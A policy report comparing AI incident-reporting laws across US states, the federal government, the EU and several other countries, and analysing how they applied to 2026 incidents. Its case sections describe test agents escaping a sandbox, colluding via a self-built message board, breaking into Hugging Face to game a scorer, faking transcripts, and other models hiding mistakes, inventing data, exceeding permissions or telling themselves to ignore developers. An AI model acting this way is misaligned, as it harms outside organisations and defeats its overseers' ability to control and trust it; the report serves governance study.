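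New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement naming their major owners and points of contact, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A company that does not file risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's office, unlike California's, can write further rules. It may consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send it their frameworks.

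The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, publication and honest statements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. California's bill once included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opponents' concerns.

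Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks only whether a company did what it had promised and what the law requires. The auditor would catch a company that promised 200 hacking exercises and ran 50, but would have no mandate to say that 200 easy exercises were a poor test.

### The federal government

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and the accord on "super intelligence". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The White House had decided not to publish its voluntary framework for testing frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026).

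The executive branch became stricter about incidents in early October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose such incidents at once and repair any damage quickly. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported, but did not specify a penalty.

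A few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The deadlines that the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December apply to the accord's audits and controls, not to this process.

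The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published that same week are one possible model. Hoefer explains that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and that the agencies also set up channels for sharing near misses. The visa applications seem to meet this definition, though they injured nobody and fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophe. The federal definition would therefore cover much more than the state ones, but companies don't have to follow it.

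At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials took a different approach, urging federal agencies to limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report them. They argued that existing thresholds for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to an anonymous official in a report carried by the Chinese financial site JRJ.

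The reversal responds to a real problem, since Hoefer notes that a candid report can serve as evidence against the company. Leniency removes part of that risk, but it does little to encourage reporting by a company that expects nobody to find out, because there is no federal penalty for staying silent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to compel AI companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*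 (Axios, October 2026). A subpoena can uncover facts that a company left out of its public account, but the commission has to suspect a problem before it sends one.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer (December 2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

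- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

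Evaluators inside a company could learn of a breakout without waiting for the company to report it. No state law makes this possible. But any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would then need the signature of President Trump, who has opposed federal legislation of this kind.

### A patchwork or a national system

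Companies that operate in all three states must deal with different agencies, deadlines and fees. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the first of these laws, SB 53, while Anthropic supported it.

Other lawyers see the three state acts as more alike than different. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". The acts' incident-reporting provisions support this view. A developer could meet the normal deadline in all three states by sending California's four items to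 every recipient within 72 hours, and the only extra work would be sending a few more copies.

The complaint is stronger for audits and future rules. Two bills introduced in May 2026 would move New York away from the common template. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require yearly checks by an outside verifier, who would need state accreditation from 2029. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks. If both passed, a developer might need one auditor for Illinois and another for New York, each examining the same framework under different rules.

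The governors defend their laws as a substitute for federal action. Gavin Newsom offered California's law as a blueprint in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. Trump, by contrast, issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI before Hochul signed New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

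SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace the state system. None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Replacing the state rules with voluntary federal reporting would remove fixed deadlines and the penalties for missing them. However, the state rules have so far required little in practice. Two of the three laws have not taken effect, and a developer whose agent broke into another company in 2026 could argue that the third did not require it to report the incident.

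## Reporting in China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

China gives some companies one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, while Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada set no deadline for reporting the failure of an AI model. South Korea's AI law is in force, but in August 2026 its government was still consulting on how quickly developers must report. Australia has promised a reporting law and expects to introduce it in 2027.

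### China

Chinese rules require reports about content and about network security. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover content and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider must give users a way to complain. If it finds that its service has produced illegal content, it must promptly stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. The measures do not define "promptly" in hours.

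Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's mandate does not cover every kind of incident. A provider would probably have to report a chatbot that gave a user instructions for making a bomb, because the instructions would be illegal content. The mandate would probably not cover a model that deceived its engineers during a test, because the public would not have seen any output and the measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

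The rules on network security are newer and much more precise. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. According to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, they cover domestic and foreign companies that operate networks or provide online services in China. That would include a developer running a chatbot there. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already contained the main reporting duties. The new measures classify incidents and standardise the procedure.

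The regulator sorts incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Companies must report anything graded relatively major or higher. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak of more than 1 million citizens' personal information as an example of a relatively major incident. According to Mondaq's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect*, a leak of "important data" is always at least relatively major, and a loss of "core data" is always at least major.

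In China, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a cybersecurity incident to the police and their supervising department. Other companies generally have four hours, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities*. The time probably runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. Companies that fail to report face penalties, and PwC's *The Next Move* (2026) ranks the requirements among the strictest in the world.

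Suppose an AI agent copies 1.2 million patient records from a chain of private clinics, and the chain's staff notice at 9 a.m. The chain must report the incident by 1 p.m., or by 10 a.m. if its network counts as critical infrastructure. If the agent copied only 800,000 records, the chain might not have to report at all. The agent's developer probably has no duty to report under these measures unless the attack also harmed its own network, even though only the developer has a full record of what the agent did.

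The measures may work better when someone steals a model's weights. Chinese law defines "important data" as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If officials put a frontier model's weights in that category, the developer would have to report a theft within hours, whereas California would require a report only after someone had been hurt.

### South Korea

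South Korea's AI Basic Act has separate rules for powerful models and sensitive uses. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 32 sets safety duties for high-performance systems and Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact ones, though one system can fall under both.

A company that sells high-impact AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The articles that set these duties do not require the company to report incidents. Companies have struggled to tell which uses count as high-impact, and the government was revising its guideline on this in September 2026, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

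Article 32 covers incident reporting and applies only to AI that meets the act's three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, cutting-edge technology and a risk of wide, serious effects on people's safety or rights. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT said in September 2025 that no model yet met the compute threshold. Models have grown since, but developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models the article now covers.

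A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and handle safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The act leaves the details to a ministerial notice. Baker Botts described an early draft that gave a developer three months to submit its results after its AI was confirmed as covered.

A draft from the summer of 2026 added deadlines for incidents. The software industry group BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, set them out in its comments to the ministry:

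| Report | Due within |
|---|---|
| The incident has happened | 24 hours of learning of it |
| First measures taken | 7 days of the first report |
| Outcome, with the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days of the first report |

If a developer learns of an incident at 10 a.m. on 3 March 2027, its first report is due by 10 a.m. on 4 March. If it files that morning, it must describe its first measures by 11 March and explain the cause by 19 March. A signatory to the EU Code would have to send its final report no later than 60 days after the incident was resolved.

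BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until an expert group, which began work in March 2026 and includes BSA, finishes reviewing the act. It also objected to several parts of the draft, including the definition of a safety incident, which covers cases in which a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights becomes real because of a fault in the AI. Since the Korean constitution protects a long list of rights, including privacy, reputation and the choice of occupation, BSA warned that companies might end up reporting minor errors. It added that if every risk that materialises becomes a reportable incident, companies may look for fewer risks.

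The point about the definition is sound, and the AI Act's wording on fundamental rights has the same weakness. But the flood of reports that BSA fears is unlikely as long as Article 32 covers only a few developers.

BSA also wants the reporting period to start only when a company has confirmed an incident. It points out that the draft does not make clear whether suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation triggers the duty to report. The draft should clarify this, but BSA's proposal would let a company delay reporting by investigating slowly. Illinois chose reasonable belief, which gives a company time to rule out false alarms without letting it wait for certainty.

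The group compared the Korean draft's 24-hour limit with the 15 days that California and the EU's rules on high-risk systems normally allow. This comparison makes the draft look more unusual than it is, because New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the EU Code gives signatories two days to report the most serious disruptions of infrastructure.

BSA's most persuasive objection concerns companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the draft, a company takes on all the duties if it changes a model substantially enough to bring it within Article 32. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to a bank, which uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, so if the model meets the other two conditions, the bank must assess risks from the original training, about which it knows almost nothing. The developer has no duties to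 the ministry because its own model was below the threshold. BSA proposes limiting the bank's duty to the risks its own changes create. That would be fairer to the bank, but nobody would have to report on the original training.

The act's penalties are light, with fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists violating a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine, so a developer that missed a deadline would probably receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored the order. During the act's grace period, the ministry is deferring most investigations as well as fines, though the US government's International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The worst safety incidents would fall within this exception.

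### Australia

Australia had no reporting duty for AI developers when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in June 2026. The government had already planned some regulation. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the expectations for data centres the government had published in March. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* says the standards would be mandatory, unlike the expectations. After the breach, the standards also became the government's means of regulating AI models.

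In early advice given in October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

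On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, will assess the models. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* said the institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities.

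The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Accepting the third recommendation commits the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Albanese's promise of mandatory notification goes further, but he did not give a deadline in hours or days.

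If Parliament adopts the review's wording, Australia's reporting duty would be unusually broad. "Misaligned behaviour" describes what a model does, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so it could cover a near miss or a model that deceives its testers. Legislators would need to define the term narrowly so that companies do not have to file a report every time a model disobeys an instruction.

The review also suggested options for changing the criminal law. Under one, a company would commit an offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). This would give developers a strong reason to secure their tests. It might also make their lawyers wary of the quick, candid reports the government wants, unless the law limits how prosecutors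 may use them.

Enforcement will depend on skilled staff and influence over developers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find staff capable of testing models and investigating incidents. The best-known frontier developers are based abroad, and PM&C advised encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to give the government more influence over them. Clayton Utz expected the legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027.

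### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a binding law with no penalties. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI in their products or services to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then to give guidance and advice. Companies do not have to report such cases, so officials may have to learn of an incident from the news or the victim before they can ask about it.

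Japan relies for testing on the G7 Code, which grew out of the process Japan launched as G7 president in 2023. Article 13 of the act requires the government to draw up guidelines that follow international norms, and official guidelines for business already direct developers of advanced AI to the Code. Japanese developers are therefore as free as other organisations to decide when sharing information about an incident is appropriate.

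In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no statute requires a developer to tell it about an incident. Other British laws cover some of the consequences of incidents. For example, an organisation that has a personal data breach must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours if the breach puts people at risk. If an AI agent broke into a hospital trust's patient records, the trust would have to report the breach, but the company that built the agent would not have to unless it was itself responsible for the data.

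Testing before release cannot replace such a duty, because it reveals nothing about a breakout that happens months later.

Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. It is more specific than the G7 Code on some points. Developers who sign it agree to use a wide variety of tests before release, carry out red-teaming, assess cybersecurity risks and measure performance against recognised standards. For systems open to the public, they also agree to third-party audits before release.

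Signatories promise to maintain a database of incidents reported to them after deployment, but they do not promise to share it. The database would still help an investigator, and the commitment goes further than the G7 Code, which only encourages such records. Wei and Heim list Canada among the countries where officials proposed mandatory reporting, but the Canadian bill lapsed.

### Uses, networks and models

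| Country | Main rule | Legal force | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Providers of public services to the authorities | "Promptly" | Illegal content |
| China | Cybersecurity incident measures, 2025 | Binding | Network operators to regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, generally 4 hours for others | Damage to networks and data |
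| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Binding, with most fines deferred | Developers of the most powerful AI to the science ministry | 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days in the 2026 draft | Harm caused by the AI |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and G7 Code | Law without penalties, and a voluntary code | No duty to report | None | Infringed rights, if officials inquire |
| UK | Testing agreements | Voluntary | No duty to report | None | Abilities found in tests |
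| Canada | Code for generative AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Developers keep their own records | None | Incidents after release |
| Australia | Planned AI standards | Bill expected in early 2027 | Frontier developers to the government | "Rapidly" | Cyber incidents and perhaps misaligned behaviour |

These rules differ mainly in whether they apply to a sensitive use, a network or a model. Suppose an agent built to write software leaves its test environment, enters a hospital's network and reads 50,000 patient records before the hospital cuts it off, without anyone being injured.

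Rules on sensitive uses, such as South Korea's for high-impact AI, would probably not apply, because nobody sold the agent for medical work. They are better suited to failures such as a triage tool repeatedly ranking urgent patients too low. That tool may use an old model trained with little compute and may not breach any computer system, so a compute threshold or a cybersecurity rule would not cover it.

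Network security rules look first to the hospital for a report, since it can identify which records the agent opened and when. In China, the hospital would have to report within hours if the breach reached the required grade, but 50,000 records would not reach that grade based on the number of people affected alone. The hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Even if it did, it could not explain why the agent left the test or say whether other copies were doing the same thing.

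Only a rule about the model itself would make the developer answer those questions. South Korea's draft comes closest among these six countries, provided the developer meets all three conditions and the ministry treats the exposure of patients' records as a violation of their rights. Like the EU's system, the draft depends on the developer noticing the intrusion first. A hospital's report could alert officials sooner, but they would still need to trace the intrusion to a developer before asking it anything.

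## How the rules handled the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. This is the best documented of the year's breakouts, because both companies and a team of outside researchers published accounts of it.

### The test and the early warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

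The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service that OpenAI hosted for them. Over two months, agents in training runs and tests turned this service into a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI described several warnings in its technical report of 26 August:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed around this time, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp what was happening |
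| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, told its vendor about the flaw and restarted the cyber tests |

The day after the tests restarted, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

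OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It already had a tool that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

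### The attack

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided the work, shared passwords they had found online and sometimes took orders from one another. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

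A flaw in the test was part of the cause. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on 21 July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR later concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

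A regulator who received only the first account would have been misinformed about the motive. This is a practical reason to require updates, as the EU Code does.

### Who found out and whom they told

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, shut it down and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model the system used. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

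OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It also said it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials, including four accounts connected to this attack. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had spoken to law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

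OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, well within the EU Code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach and California's 15-day deadline for a critical safety incident. The damaging delay came earlier, after OpenAI discovered the takeover of its own service on 5 July. If a law had required a report within 72 hours of that discovery, officials would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have allowed a report as late as 20 July. But as far as OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July, the agents had damaged only the company's own systems, and neither California nor the EU clearly requires companies to report such damage.

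### What the outside investigation could not settle

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security damage extended, or whether OpenAI had investigated and responded properly. METR could not judge the decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to restart testing on 7 July, though both fell within those dates. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it remained an open question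 what OpenAI had known and when.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with developers, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

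The evidence was hard to check. There was far too much for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have caught them. The agents had also tried to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, which all appeared to be small experiments, and METR could not rule out that some agents had successfully altered other records.

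The figures for how many agents took part are fairly reliable, since METR matched a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Its account of the agents' motives is less certain. METR did not try to establish how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

### Why California did not require a report

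On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody was injured, nobody is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth kind, deception by a model, applies. The law excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. The agents faked parts of their transcripts because they expected OpenAI's scorer to read them, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer.

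OpenAI could answer, perhaps correctly, that the fakes were small experiments and did not materially increase catastrophic risk. But METR published its findings on the faked records 16 days after the hearing, so legislators could not have used them to question Snow.

The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. State Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Within weeks of the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it showed the need for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once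 fought*.

### Whether the EU required a report

Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI informed the AI Office, but accounts differ on when. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had found out from a blog post, but as a member of the European Parliament, he may not have known about a confidential notice to the Commission.

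Notifying the AI Office does not show that OpenAI had to, since a cautious company might do so anyway. The argument that it was obliged to report has four steps:

1. OpenAI provides general-purpose models with systemic risk, so Article 55 of the AI Act has required it to report serious incidents since August 2025.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Agents running on it ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied part of a private dataset into a public one.
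3. The duty also covers the unreleased prototype, because Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".
4. The break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Commission's guidelines treat as reportable.

If all this is right, the Code gave OpenAI until 25 July, five days after it learned of its models' involvement.

The main argument against a duty rests on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the act's scope. The prototype fits the exemption well because OpenAI never intended to sell it. Recital 115 cannot override an article.

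Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the act. The Commission's guidelines likewise count some internal use as placing a model on the market. OpenAI describes the prototype as a research model, so the guidelines would probably bring it under the act only if the company had also used it to build or run something it sold.

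The exemption is much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it. The company could argue that the version in the test, without its usual filters, was not the one customers used. That argument seems weak, since removing filters does not create a new model.

Opponents of a duty to report have a better argument about the harm. Nobody died or fell ill, and Hugging Face rebuilt its systems, so the disruption was not irreversible. The company would probably struggle to show serious damage to property or a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. That leaves only the Commission's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which is not in the act's definition and which a court could reject.

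OpenAI's safest course was to report the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, especially as it had signed the Code. But the case that it was legally required to do so depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. If the prototype alone had broken into Hugging Face, the company could have argued strongly that it had no legal duty to report.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office could not compel OpenAI to answer questions in July, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. It has since sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission is investigating both companies over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, as Euronews reported in October. The companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient.

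Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The EU may be able to avoid part of the legal dispute, because Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers to assess and reduce risks. The AI Office could examine OpenAI's security for GPT-5.6 Sol without first proving that the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident. The research exemption would still be an obstacle for models that a company never releases.

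By late November the Commission was still questioning both companies, as Uuk reported, but it had not announced a finding, an order or a fine.

### How the other incidents came to light

The table compares the Hugging Face attack with five other incidents that involved outside websites or organisations. It leaves out the British institute's test because a government body ran it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How the public learned of it |
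|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | By October | Not through a duty on developers, since Australia had none |
| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | By July | About the end of July | Anthropic |
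| State Department visa forms (Anthropic) | By early October | By early October | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | By September | 18 September | Google |

The delay before the public learned of an incident varied widely, even within one company. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public eight days after the attack ended, but the German wiki incident became public roughly four months after the agents' activity there began. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had security staff and tools that caught the intrusion within days, whereas the wiki was dormant. A victim without such staff may never discover an intrusion, or may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

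A test partner connected Anthropic's models to the internet by mistake, and the models then entered the three organisations' systems. Anthropic announced this, and Meta disclosed its own breakout, within days of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure prompted others to look for similar cases or to publish those they had already found.

The Google case resembles Anthropic's. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model believed these details were within the scope of the test. If so, it misunderstood the limits of its task, unlike many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which knew they had exceeded theirs.

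The visa applications caused less damage than the break-ins, but they prompted the White House to demand that developers disclose such incidents immediately. In this case, officials were among those affected.

### OpenAI's disclosure policy

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

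- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed passwords, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up earnings figures it could not find.
- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user.
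- Models exchanged answers through the message board they had built in OpenAI's software service.
- Agents uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could retrieve it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Most of these incidents would not be reportable under the laws described earlier, because they did no serious harm. The first incident comes closest to California's category of deception, since a model that generates instructions for itself to ignore its developers undermines their control. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

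OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosing future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, which will generally include complex ones involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

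The policy goes further than any of the laws in one respect, because it commits OpenAI to telling the public and not just a regulator. It also covers misbehaviour that has harmed nobody. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

The weakness is the third track, which has the loosest deadline but would probably cover the cases that matter most to outsiders, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI has a reason for allowing more time, since publishing details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it could help other attackers. It may issue a short initial notice in the meantime, but has not promised to. Because OpenAI set the deadlines itself, it can also extend them.

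### What a count of episodes means

Axios also reported that companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. A company that searches its records for suspicious behaviour will collect many harmless cases, such as an agent that tried a blocked website once and then moved on, so this figure is not a count of breakouts.

The number also depends on what a company counts. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents and more than 17,000 recorded events. For this attack, a company that counted agents would report a figure about 700 times higher than one that counted incidents.

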